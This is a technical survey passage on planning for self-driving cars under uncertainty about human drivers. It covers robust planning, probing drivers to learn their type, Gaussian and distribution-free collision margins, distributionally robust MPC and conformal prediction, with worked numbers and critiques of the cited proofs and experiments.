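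The planner gives each plan a pessimistic score, $\hat V^r$, which is the sum of the lowest rewards anywhere in the interval at each step. By Theorem 2, this score never exceeds the plan's true value. If the pessimistic prediction contains no collision, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the real vehicle will not collide either, provided the model's assumptions hold. This safety guarantee applies to each encounter and does not rely on a large penalty for collisions.

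The score can be far too pessimistic because the worst case at each step may come from a different driver. For example, it can combine one driver who accelerates in the first second with another who brakes in the next, although no single driver in the region does both.

### Three costs of caution

Theorem 3 bounds how much value the method gives up compared with the best plan $a_\star$ for a known driver:

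$$V(a_\star) - \hat V^r(a_K) \;\le\; \Delta_\omega \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{\beta_N(\delta)^2}{\lambda_{\min}(G_N)}\right) \;+\; O\!\left(K^{-\frac{\log 1/\gamma}{\log \kappa}}\right)$$

The first term is the loss from guarding against disturbances, such as a driver's momentary lapses, and learning cannot remove it. The second is the loss from uncertainty about the driver's weights, where $\lambda_{\min}(G_N)$ measures the information in the direction that the data cover worst.

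The third is the loss from an incomplete search for the best plan. The planner examines $K$ branches of a tree of possible actions, and $\kappa$ reflects how many of those branches are nearly as good as the best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 2$, halving this loss requires examining about 96 times as many branches.

Leurent and colleagues show how fast the performance loss from estimation error shrinks under persistent excitation, meaning that the observations keep providing information about every unknown weight. The information $\lambda_{\min}(G_N)$ then grows in proportion to the number of observations $N$, and the loss falls roughly as $\log N / N$. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 would reduce it fiftyfold.

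As written, their condition requires each observation on its own to be informative about all the weights. The driving model cannot satisfy this, because one measurement of acceleration cannot separate three weights. The proof would work equally well if the condition instead applied to every short series of observations.

Ordinary traffic often fails even this weaker condition. A driver who follows at the preferred speed and distance keeps all three features at zero, whatever the weights are. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, tested four common models of how drivers follow the car ahead. In theory, the data almost always determine each model's parameters, at least locally. But with moderate measurement error, they found, in each model, different parameters that produced nearly the same motion. One of these models is linear in the gap and relative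 speed, much like the one above. Two sets of weights that fit steady driving equally well may predict different reactions to a merge.

The $\log N / N$ rate also depends on a step in the appendix that does not hold. The proof bounds the width of the predicted interval by a multiple of the range of disturbances, so without disturbances the interval would have no width. But even without disturbances, a quantity that starts at 1 and decays at an unknown rate between 1 and 1.1 could be anywhere from 0.333 to 0.368 after one unit of time. This width is proportional to the uncertainty in the decay rate, not to its square. The argument therefore supports only a rate of $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, which falls about sevenfold between 100 and 10,000 observations. The safety result in Theorem 2 does not use this step.

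### When the other car's route is unknown

The features depend on which lane a driver is following, so the planner needs a separate model for each route the driver might take. When an observation is impossible under a route's model, the planner discards that route. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case total over the remaining routes.

Suppose the ego vehicle is at an intersection and an approaching car may go straight or turn off:

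| Plan | Other car goes straight | Other car turns off |
|---|---|---|
| Creep forward, then stop | 80 | 60 |
| Creep forward, then go | 0 | 90 |
| Wait | 70 | 70 |

A planner that solved each case separately would give creeping forward a value of 80 or more and prefer it to waiting. But those values assume that the planner knows the route and can choose a different second action for each one. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, therefore fix the whole sequence of actions before taking the worst case, and the 2020 method does the same. The worst-case values of the sequences are then 60, 0 and 70, so the vehicle waits.

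The planner learns from whatever it observes, but this rule evaluates each plan as if the vehicle would learn nothing while carrying it out. If the other car's route became clear while the ego vehicle crept forward, creeping forward would guarantee 80.

Leurent and colleagues tested the 2020 method at a simulated intersection, where the ego vehicle followed a fixed path and could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They compared it with planners that trusted a single best estimate, and with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each planner drove 100 episodes with different random seeds:

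| Planner | Collisions | Lowest return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows drivers' weights and routes | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Robust, routes unknown | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Best estimate, routes known | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Best estimate, routes guessed | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Trained DQN | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The robust planner had no collisions, and its average return was only 0.2 lower than that of the planner that was told the routes. The 33 per cent figure shows how dangerous it is to commit to the single most likely route. The DQN had also collided about 1,058 times during its 3,000 training episodes.

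Zero collisions in 100 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of 3 per cent. The appendix sets $\delta$ to 0.9. Taken literally, this gives only a 10 per cent chance that the region contains the true weights, though the intended confidence was probably 90 per cent. The simulated drivers also followed the kind of model that the planner assumed, and Leurent and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only as good as this assumption. Theorem 3 does not cover the test, because it requires a smooth reward and the test's reward drops to zero on collision.

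### Learning by probing

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a robot car provoke reactions that would help it tell whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. The car's reward included the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the driver's state. It learned to nudge into the driver's lane, brake in front of the driver and inch into an intersection. In a simulator study with eight people, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone, the car identified the driver's state more accurately by probing than by watching passively. When the driver appeared distracted, the car moved back into its own lane.

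A planner can also probe without an explicit reward for information if it takes its own future learning into account, an approach called dual control. If the driver were equally likely to yield or accelerate, a probe that fully revealed the driver's type would be worth making if it reduced the planner's reward by less than 3 units. If the driver's reaction indicated the right type only 80 per cent of the time, that limit would fall to 1.8 units.

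*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a planner that learns about a driver during a simulated ramp merge. The planner considers a tree of possible reactions and updates its belief about the driver along each branch. The ego vehicle accelerated after 0.8 seconds, detected the driver yielding and merged ahead at 5.2 seconds without braking. The simulated driver could only be cautious or aggressive. The planner can violate its safety constraints for a penalty in its objective, because satisfying them for every sampled reaction may be impossible. In the highway tests, most planning cycles took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, longer than the 0.2-second step.

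Probing may be needed only briefly. The controller in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* used dual control for 8.6 per cent of its merge and switched to worst-case planning as it approached the merge point.

Real drivers may not react to a probe as clearly as simulated ones do. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a simulator experiment in which 30 people decided whether to overtake as another vehicle approached. In some trials, the oncoming vehicle braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for 2 seconds and then returned to its original speed. Over 3,438 decisions, there was no evidence that this changed what people chose or how quickly they chose. Earlier research found that similar manoeuvres affected drivers at intersections, so the value of a probe probably depends on the situation. If drivers ignore a probe, the vehicle gives up some driving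 performance and learns little about them.

### A margin that widens with doubt

In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) combine probing with a safety margin that depends on how well the vehicle knows the driver. They represent the driver characteristic as a single number $\theta$, from cooperative to aggressive. A Kalman filter, which updates a Gaussian belief after each noisy measurement, maintains an estimate $\hat\theta_k$ and its variance $P_k$. The remaining ambiguity is

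$$\rho_k = \frac{P_k}{1+P_k}$$

which is close to 1 when the vehicle knows almost nothing and falls to 0 as it becomes certain. The planner adds a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{info}}$ times the average ambiguity predicted over the horizon. Probing lowers this penalty, but the possible saving shrinks as the vehicle learns, so probing fades out without a rule for when to stop.

The required safety margin is $h_{\text{safe}} + \kappa P_k$, where $P_k$ is the variance. The planner compares this requirement with the CVaR of the predicted margin, which is the average margin in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If $h_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 2 metres, the required margin is 3 metres when the variance is 1 and 1.5 metres when it is 0.25. The constraint is soft, so the planner can violate it but incurs a penalty.

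### Deriving the bound

Let $J_k(U)$ be the planned cost of a sequence of actions $U$ under the vehicle's belief at step $k$, without the ambiguity penalty. Let $J_k^{\text{ref}}(U)$ be the cost that the same planner would calculate if it knew $\theta$. The theorem bounds the gap between the plan $U_k^\star$ that the vehicle chooses and the best plan for a known driver:

$$\Delta_k = J_k^{\text{ref}}(U_k^\star) - \min_U J_k^{\text{ref}}(U)$$

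The proof first bounds how much probing can add to the plan's cost. The average predicted ambiguity is at least 0, and at most $\rho_k$ because the variance is assumed never to rise. Changing the plan can therefore reduce the penalty by at most $\lambda_{\text{info}}\,\rho_k$. If the solver's plan is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best, its cost exceeds that of the best plan without probing by at most $\lambda_{\text{info}}\,\rho_k + \varepsilon_k$.

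Next comes the cost of a wrong belief. For any fixed plan, the theorem assumes that replacing the belief with the true $\theta$ changes the cost by at most

$$d_k = L_1\,|\hat\theta_k - \theta| + L_2\,(P_k + c_k)$$

where $c_k$ measures how errors in $\theta$ are correlated with errors in the rest of the state. As in the bound by Sikchi and colleagues, the error counts twice, once for each of the two plans:

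$$\Delta_k \le \lambda_{\text{info}}\,\rho_k + \varepsilon_k + 2d_k$$

If the filter's variance is honest, the expected error $|\hat\theta_k - \theta|$ is at most $\sqrt{P_k}$, and $c_k$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{P_k}$. While the variance stays below some limit, $P_k$ is at most a constant times $\rho_k$. The expected gap at step $k$ is therefore at most $C_1\rho_k + C_2\sqrt{\rho_k} + \varepsilon_k$. Summing over $T$ steps and using $\sum\sqrt{\rho_k} \le \sqrt{T\sum\rho_k}$ gives Theorem 1:

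$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \Delta_k\right] \le C_2\sqrt{T A_T} + C_1 A_T + E_T$$

Here $A_T$ is the expected total of the ambiguities $\rho_k$ over the $T$ steps, and $E_T$ is the expected total of the solver errors $\varepsilon_k$.

### If variance falls as 1/k

When every observation is equally informative and the driver's characteristic is constant, the variance falls roughly as $1/k$. Taking $P_k = 1/k$ gives $\rho_k = 1/(k+1)$, so the accumulated ambiguity $A_T$ grows like $\log T$. The bound then grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is sublinear. With $C_1 = C_2 = 1$ and a perfect solver:

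| Steps with one driver | Time | $A_T$ | Bound on the sum | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 s | 3.3 | 14.8 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 6.5 | 87 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 17 min | 8.8 | 305 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 h | 13.4 | 3,673 | 0.0037 |

The logarithm in the bound comes from the last inequality in the proof. Adding up $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ directly gives a total that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

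But a merge lasts only 40 steps, and the next one involves a different driver. If the variance returns to its starting value each time, every merge adds 3.3 to $A_T$, and the bound per step stays at 0.37 however many merges the vehicle makes. The bound per step also doesn't shrink with a single driver if the observations carry no information about $\theta$. The bound therefore grows sublinearly only if the vehicle has a long encounter with one driver whose behavior reveals $\theta$, or if its starting beliefs keep improving from one driver to the next.

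The theorem also compares planning costs rather than outcomes on the road. Each $\Delta_k$ is a predicted cost over the next 40 or 60 steps, so consecutive terms count many of the same future steps. The reference planner is given $\theta$ but uses the same model of how drivers with that characteristic behave. If the model is wrong for every value of $\theta$, both planners make the same mistake, which the theorem does not measure.

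The proof requires soft safety constraints, which add a penalty to the planning objective for each predicted violation. If the constraints were hard, a plan that looks acceptable under the vehicle's belief could be forbidden once $\theta$ is known, and no finite $L_1$ would bound the difference. A high penalty discourages violations but increases $L_1$ and $L_2$, which loosens the bound. Whatever the size of the penalty, the bound does not limit the probability of a collision.

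### Drivers who change their minds

Both methods assume that the driver's characteristic is constant. In *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) fitted recorded motorway traffic with a model that lets a driver switch between several sets of parameters, and found that driving does shift between distinct modes. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites an earlier finding that fluctuations in how people follow other cars come mainly from inconsistency within drivers rather than differences between them. Sadigh and colleagues note that a robot car's probing may itself make a defensive driver more aggressive.

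Suppose a driver yields for 2 seconds ($\theta = -1$), then loses patience and accelerates for 2 seconds ($\theta = 1$). If the filter weights every observation equally, its estimate after these 4 seconds is 0, with a variance of 1/40, or a standard deviation of 0.16. The true value is now 1, so the estimate is wrong by more than six standard deviations, and the safety margin is also at its narrowest.

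A Kalman filter's variance depends on how informative the measurements should be under the model, and does not grow when they contradict it. The theorem assumes that the variance is still calibrated, meaning that the average squared error is at most $P_k$. The method by Leurent and colleagues is partly protected against a wrong model because it can reject one that no longer fits the observations. But if it rejects every model it has, its guarantee no longer applies.

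### Collisions in simulation

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared their planner with four others in 5,000 simulated encounters between two vehicles, 500 for each planner in each of two scenarios:

| Planner | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin with probing | 94.6% | 6 | 93.2% | 7 |
| Sampling-based dual control | 92.6% | 7 | 91.6% | 8 |
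| Dual control that anticipates a safety filter | 91.4% | 8 | 90.4% | 8 |
| Probing with fixed safety constraints | 86.6% | 15 | 84.4% | 16 |
| CVaR planning without probing | 85.6% | 16 | 82.6% | 19 |

In the merge, the new planner's collision rate was 1.2 per cent and the next best planner's was 1.4 per cent. That is a difference of one collision, which is no evidence that either is safer. The evidence is stronger against the last two planners, which had 31 and 35 collisions over both scenarios, compared with 13 for the new planner. Even so, the new planner collided in about one merge in 80, far too often for a real road. Its reported solver time for the merge was 0.32 seconds, three times the length of a step, while sampling-based dual control took 0.08 seconds.

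The simulated drivers in these tests had a fixed characteristic. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) had tested an earlier planner at the same speeds with drivers who always reacted predictably to a probe.

A second experiment of 2,880 runs removed parts of the new planner, while varying the initial uncertainty, the quality of the sensors and the drivers' aggressiveness:

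| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |
| Probing without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Treats the estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |

The fixed margin had the lowest collision rate, at 0.5 per cent. Making the margin depend on the filter's confidence saved more than 2 seconds and raised the success rate, but the collision rate was 0.9 per cent. If the runs were split equally among the four versions, these rates correspond to about four collisions and six or seven, too few to establish a difference. A higher rate is still plausible for the adaptive planner, because it allows smaller gaps once the filter is confident, and the filter is sometimes wrong.

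## Collision-probability limits and the Gaussian assumption

The planner that widens its margin when it is unsure of the driver uses a Gaussian forecast to estimate how close the two cars could come in the worst cases. Planners that limit the probability of a collision often assume a Gaussian too, because it turns the limit into a simple minimum distance. That distance can be far too short if the distribution of the driver's possible futures is not Gaussian.

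### From a forecast to a minimum distance

Suppose the ego vehicle merges ahead. Its clearance $c$ at a given step is the distance from its rear bumper to the human driver's front bumper, and a negative clearance means a collision. Because the human model is uncertain about the driver's position, $c$ has a probability distribution. A chance constraint requires

$$\mathbb{P}(c < 0) \le \varepsilon$$

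If $c$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a collision is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. The constraint becomes

$$m \ge z\,\sigma, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

The planner only has to keep the expected clearance above $z$ standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ metres, a 5 per cent limit at one step gives $z = 1.645$ and a margin of 0.82 metres.

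Limiting the collision probability over the whole merge requires a larger margin. The planner can divide the total limit among the steps, using the inequality given earlier (the union bound). With a total of 5 per cent, each of the 40 steps gets 0.125 per cent, which raises $z$ to about 3.02 and the margin to 1.51 metres.

How much of this extra distance is necessary depends on how correlated the forecast errors are between steps. If the expected clearance is constant and the errors are independent, the exact calculation also gives 1.51 metres. If the forecast is off by the same distance at every step, 0.82 metres is enough.

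The limit also covers only one 4-second plan. A vehicle that keeps replanning and allows a 0.125 per cent risk at each step it carries out could average up to 45 unsafe steps per hour, though there may be no car close enough to hit for most of that hour.

### Counting how bad the worst cases are

A chance constraint treats a predicted overlap of one centimetre like one of five metres. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account by averaging the clearance over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For a Gaussian,

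$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(c) = m - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Keeping the average of the worst 5 per cent above zero takes 2.06 standard deviations, or 1.03 metres. This also satisfies the 5 per cent chance constraint. If the average of the worst 5 per cent is not negative, the mildest of those cases cannot be negative either, so at most 5 per cent of all cases are collisions. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu use this implication in their probing controller.

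Overlap is only a rough measure of harm, since the injuries in a real collision depend more on the speed of impact.

### What the Gaussian shape contributes

Suppose the planner trusts the mean and variance of the forecast but not its shape. For any $a > 0$, a collision makes $(m + a - c)^2$ at least $(m+a)^2$, so the probability of a collision is at most $(\sigma^2 + a^2)/(m+a)^2$. Choosing $a = \sigma^2/m$ makes this as small as possible and gives Cantelli's inequality:

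$$\mathbb{P}(c \le 0) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m^2}$$

Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, build a planner on this inequality and two tighter ones. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9 if the distribution has a single peak. Gauss's inequality gives $2\sigma^2/(9m^2)$ if the distribution is also symmetric. With $\sigma = 0.5$ metres, the required margins are:

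| What the planner assumes | 5% at one step | 5% over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.82 m | 1.51 m |
| Gaussian, with CVaR | 1.03 m | 1.65 m |
| Single peak, symmetric | 1.05 m | 6.7 m |
| Single peak | 1.40 m | 9.4 m |
| Mean and variance only | 2.18 m | 14.1 m |

Without the Gaussian assumption, the margin for the whole merge grows from 3 standard deviations to 28 and takes up nearly all of the 15-metre gap. The difference increases as the limit gets stricter. At a limit of one in ten million per step, the Gaussian margin is 2.6 metres, while Cantelli's inequality gives about 1,600 metres. At such a level, a Gaussian planner's safety guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail, which ordinary sets of test drives are too small to check.

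Cantelli's inequality must hold even for a distribution in which the driver is 14.15 metres back in 799 encounters out of 800 and touching the ego vehicle in the other one. This is physically possible by the end of the horizon, because a driver who was expected to hold a steady speed but accelerated at 1.8 m/s² would gain 14 metres in 4 seconds. Gaining as much in half a second would require accelerating at 113 m/s², which is physically impossible, so the inequality is much too cautious early in the plan.

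### How drivers break the assumption

The driver in the merge example leaves a gap of 23 metres by yielding or 7 metres by accelerating. If the two are equally likely, the gap has a mean of 15 metres and a standard deviation of about 8. A single Gaussian with these values gives a 3 per cent chance of a collision. This is far above 0.125 per cent, so the planner rejects the merge, even though neither choice leads to a collision and the driver almost never ends up 15 metres back.

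A single Gaussian can also greatly understate the risk of collision. Suppose 99 per cent of drivers hold their speed and 1 per cent fail to notice the ego vehicle and accelerate at 2 m/s², which more than closes the gap. The mean clearance is then 14.8 metres and the standard deviation 1.7 metres. The Gaussian formula gives a risk below one in a billion billion, but the true risk is about 1 per cent. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.25 per cent, which is close to the true risk because the inequality's worst case is a distribution with two peaks, like this forecast.

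Heavy tails cause trouble even when there is only one peak. Suppose the clearance follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off much more slowly than a Gaussian's, and has the same standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the planner still uses the Gaussian margin, the actual risk is:

| Limit per step | Gaussian margin | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
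| 5% | 0.82 m | 3.3% |
| 0.125% | 1.51 m | 0.68% |
| 0.00001% | 2.60 m | 0.14% |

The heavy tails do no harm at the loosest limit. At the strictest one, the actual risk is about 14,000 times the limit.

A planner that treats persistent errors as independent underestimates the standard deviation itself. As in the earlier calculation, acceleration errors of 1 m/s² give a position error of about 1.5 metres after 4 seconds if they are independent from step to step, and 8 metres if each driver's error stays constant. A planner that assumes independence and keeps 3.02 standard deviations away therefore leaves a gap of about 4.5 metres. If the errors are in fact constant, the chance of a collision at the last step is about 29 per cent instead of 0.125 per cent.

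### A separate Gaussian for each manoeuvre

A mixture forecast gives each possible manoeuvre its own probability and its own Gaussian. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum-distance rule to each manoeuvre separately, with the same risk limit for every manoeuvre, however unlikely. Errors in the probabilities therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee, but it still requires each Gaussian to be correct and the list of manoeuvres to be complete.

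The guarantee also fails if no plan satisfies the constraints. The researchers describe a "robust" version of the planner that adds margin to prevent this. They prove that if this version has a valid plan at the start of the manoeuvre, it will have one at every later step (recursive feasibility). The proof requires the forecast to become more certain during the encounter, and its mean to move by no more than the shrinking spread allows.

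Ren and colleagues tested their planners at two simulated intersections, with 100 runs at each and a 5 per cent limit on collision probability. The forecasts came from Trajectron++, a neural network. In earlier work on real intersection data, its predictions of where a vehicle would be in 4 seconds had varied by up to 28 metres. A contingency planner made a separate plan for each group of manoeuvres, and all the plans shared the same first step.

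| Planner | Valid plan throughout, T-intersection | Valid plan throughout, star intersection | Travel time, T-intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93% | 92% | 6.9 s |
| Robust | 85% | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Contingency | 97% | 95% | 6.6 s |
| Plans once, never replans | 0% | 0% | – |

The robust planner failed to find a valid plan most often, although it is the only one with a proof. Trajectron++ did not meet the proof's condition, because its forecasts shifted too much when cars turned. All the planners were also too slow to use on the road. The longest solve in each run averaged between 3 and 14 seconds, while the simulation replanned every half second.

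Ren and colleagues report a collision rate of zero whenever the planner completed the manoeuvre, but they measured it by drawing 10,000 positions from the same mixtures that the planner had used. The result shows that the constraints were stricter than a 5 per cent limit requires, but not whether the mixtures describe drivers accurately.

### Bounds that use only moments

The planner by Wang, Jasour and Williams does not require the parts of the mixture to be Gaussian. It draws an ellipse around the ego vehicle and covers the other car with circles, so that the cars cannot touch while the circles' centres stay outside the ellipse. Whether a centre is inside depends on a quadratic function of its position. The planner calculates the mean and variance of that function from the forecast's moments, which are averages of powers of the position up to the fourth. It then applies one of the three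 inequalities.

They also prove that bounding each part of the mixture separately is never looser than bounding the whole. In the merge, where the human driver is equally likely to yield or accelerate, Cantelli's inequality limits the final-step risk to 22 per cent when applied to the whole distribution and to 0.28 per cent when applied to each choice separately. If each part also has a single peak, the bound falls to 0.123 per cent, so merging ahead just meets the 0.125 per cent limit without any Gaussian assumption.

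The method still depends on accurate moments, and it assumes that the forecast does not change with the ego vehicle's plan. Wang, Jasour and Williams tested it on 100 simulated U-turns with a 5-second horizon, using hand-specified forecasts. Planning took 12.9 milliseconds on average. The planner found a solution more reliably, and with a lower objective value, when they cut off each Gaussian at two standard deviations. They justify the cutoff by the physical limits on where a car can go. But a Gaussian puts nearly 5 per cent of its probability beyond two standard deviations along each axis, so the cutoff is safe only if the car cannot physically go beyond it.

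### Guarding against every distribution near the estimate

Distributionally robust planning allows for error in the forecast. The planner's constraints must hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions close enough to the estimated one. For example, Cantelli's inequality applies to the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) notes that such sets make planners substantially more conservative.

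Another common choice, which *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, is a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of recorded samples of how obstacles moved. Even a small ball can make a collision limit hard to meet. If the forecast puts the driver exactly 7 metres back, a ball with a radius of 5 centimetres includes a distribution in which the driver touches the ego vehicle 0.7 per cent of the time, because moving 0.7 per cent of the probability by 7 metres is an average shift of only about 5 centimetres. To meet the 0.125 per cent limit, the radius would have to be below 9 millimetres.

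Robust planners can therefore fail to find an acceptable plan. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) reports that, in tests on a simulated Formula 1 car, two distributionally robust controllers often became infeasible, while two others kept finding plans but did not stay safe when the disturbances changed. Conformal prediction instead sizes its safety regions directly from past errors.

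For drivers who choose between a few manoeuvres, the ambiguity set can cover the probabilities of those choices. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) models the driver as a Markov chain, in which the next manoeuvre depends only on the current one. It groups the observed transitions by starting manoeuvre and estimates a set of possible probabilities for each group. Schuurmans and Patrinos prove recursive feasibility for a planner of this kind in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021).

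Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Safe, Learning-Based MPC for Highway Driving under Lane-Change Uncertainty*, applied the method to drivers who may change lanes on a motorway. The driver's desired lane switches with unknown probabilities, and the ambiguity set shrinks as the ego vehicle gathers observations. This prevents the planner from relying too heavily on a short observation. If a driver stays in lane for 40 steps, the simplest estimate of the chance of a lane change is zero, but a chance of up to 7.2 per cent per step is still consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence. The limit falls to 0.75 per cent after 400 steps without a lane change, but a merge is over after 40 steps.

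### Learning how a driver's choice depends on both cars

In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) let the probability of each driver choice vary with the positions and speeds of both cars, unlike a plain Markov chain, in which the choice does not depend on the ego vehicle's actions. Their human model is a classifier that learns these probabilities from data, and their ambiguity set comes from a bound on the classifier's error.

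They train the classifier to minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p(y \mid x)$ over recorded situations $x$ and choices $y$. The true probabilities $p$ would achieve the lowest possible value. The amount by which $\hat p$ exceeds it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}$$

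Learning theory limits this excess. For the simple logistic classifier in their experiment, trained on $n$ independent samples, the excess is with probability $1-\alpha$ at most

$$r = \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}\left(2 + \sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $B$ limits the size of the inputs and $R$ the size of the classifier's weights.

This bounds the average over all situations, but the planner needs a bound for its current situation. If the average divergence is at most $r$, then by Markov's inequality the divergence exceeds $\sqrt r$ in at most a fraction $\sqrt r$ of situations. The ambiguity set therefore contains every $p$ whose divergence from $\hat p$ is at most $\sqrt r$, and it includes the driver's true probabilities with confidence at least $(1-\sqrt r)(1-\alpha)$.

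In the experiment $BR = 18$. Taking $\alpha = 0.05$, and supposing the classifier estimates a 5 per cent chance that the driver will not brake, the formulas give:

| Samples | $r$ | Guaranteed confidence | Highest chance of not braking in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | None | – |
| 1 million | 0.085 | 67% | 28% |
| 1 billion | 0.0027 | 90% | 13% |

With 1,000 samples, $r$ is above 1 for any choice of $\alpha$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiment's time step is one second, so at one choice per step, recording a billion samples would take nearly 32 years of uninterrupted encounters.

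The planner lays out the driver's possible choices as a tree and works backwards from the end, using the worst probabilities in the set at each branch. It applies the union bound over the whole tree to limit the chance of coming too close. With two choices at each of six steps, the tree has 64 end points. The tree for the 40-step merge would have about a trillion, so a planner would have to leave out most branches.

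Börve and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crossing from 15 metres away at 20 km/h. The human driver either brakes or drives on. The planner had to keep the chance of the cars coming within 3 metres of each other below 10 per cent, and it planned only once. The researchers compared this planner with a robust one that guards against every possible sequence of choices, and with one that is given the true probabilities.

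| Planner | Expected cost | Ego vehicle crosses first | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 188.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 1,000 samples | 45.3 | 50.0% | about 0% |
| 1 million samples | 30.5 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| 1 billion samples | 24.4 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| True probabilities | 18.9 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

The first 1,000 samples cut the cost by three quarters, although the theorem gives no guarantee at that sample size. Börve and colleagues infer that a few very unlikely sequences had been limiting the robust planner. The cost fell slowly after that, and they suggest that their bounds may be too conservative. Even the planner that used the true probabilities took less than a third of the risk it was allowed.

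The experiment favours the method, because the simulated driver chose by the same logistic formula that the classifier fits, and the planner knew exactly how the driver would carry out each choice. The experiment may also violate a condition of the bound. The inputs are the times the two cars need to reach the crossing, and the chosen $B$ limits each to about 4.2 seconds, but a car 10 metres away that has slowed to 2 m/s needs 5 seconds.

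The confidence levels also apply to a single situation drawn at random from the same kind of traffic as the training data. But a plan passes through several situations, and the ego vehicle's actions help determine which ones. Börve and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the planner satisfies its collision limit and always has a valid plan.

The ambiguity set protects the planner against wrong probabilities for the listed driver choices, but not against a choice missing from the list. The tree can represent a driver who brakes, hesitates and then accelerates, because the driver can choose again at every step. Swerving around the ego vehicle is not a listed choice, so every distribution in the set gives it probability zero.

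## Calibrating predictions on recorded traffic with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures how wrong the human model was in recorded encounters and uses those errors to set how far the ego vehicle should stay from the predicted positions. It avoids the Gaussian assumption and the need to list everything a driver might do, but it assumes that the next encounter is like the recorded ones.

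### From recorded errors to a radius

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, developers train the human model on one part of their data and keep the rest for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that works with any predictive model. For the merge it has four steps:

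1. Run the human model on each held-out merge and predict where the driver will be 4 seconds later.
2. Record the error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the radius $C$. Here $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up.
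4. In a new merge, allow only plans that stay clear of every position within $C$ of the predicted one.

With 19 held-out merges and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, $p$ is 19, so the radius is the largest recorded error. If that error is 6 metres and the model predicts a gap of 15 metres, the planner assumes the gap could be as small as 9 metres.

The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent encounters drawn from the same traffic meet this condition. Each of the 20 errors, the new merge's and the 19 recorded ones, is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds all the recorded ones with probability 1/20 and otherwise lies within the radius. In general, the coverage, the probability that the region contains what happens, is at least $p/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. Lindemann, Zhao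 and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that if ties have probability zero, coverage exceeds $1-\delta$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

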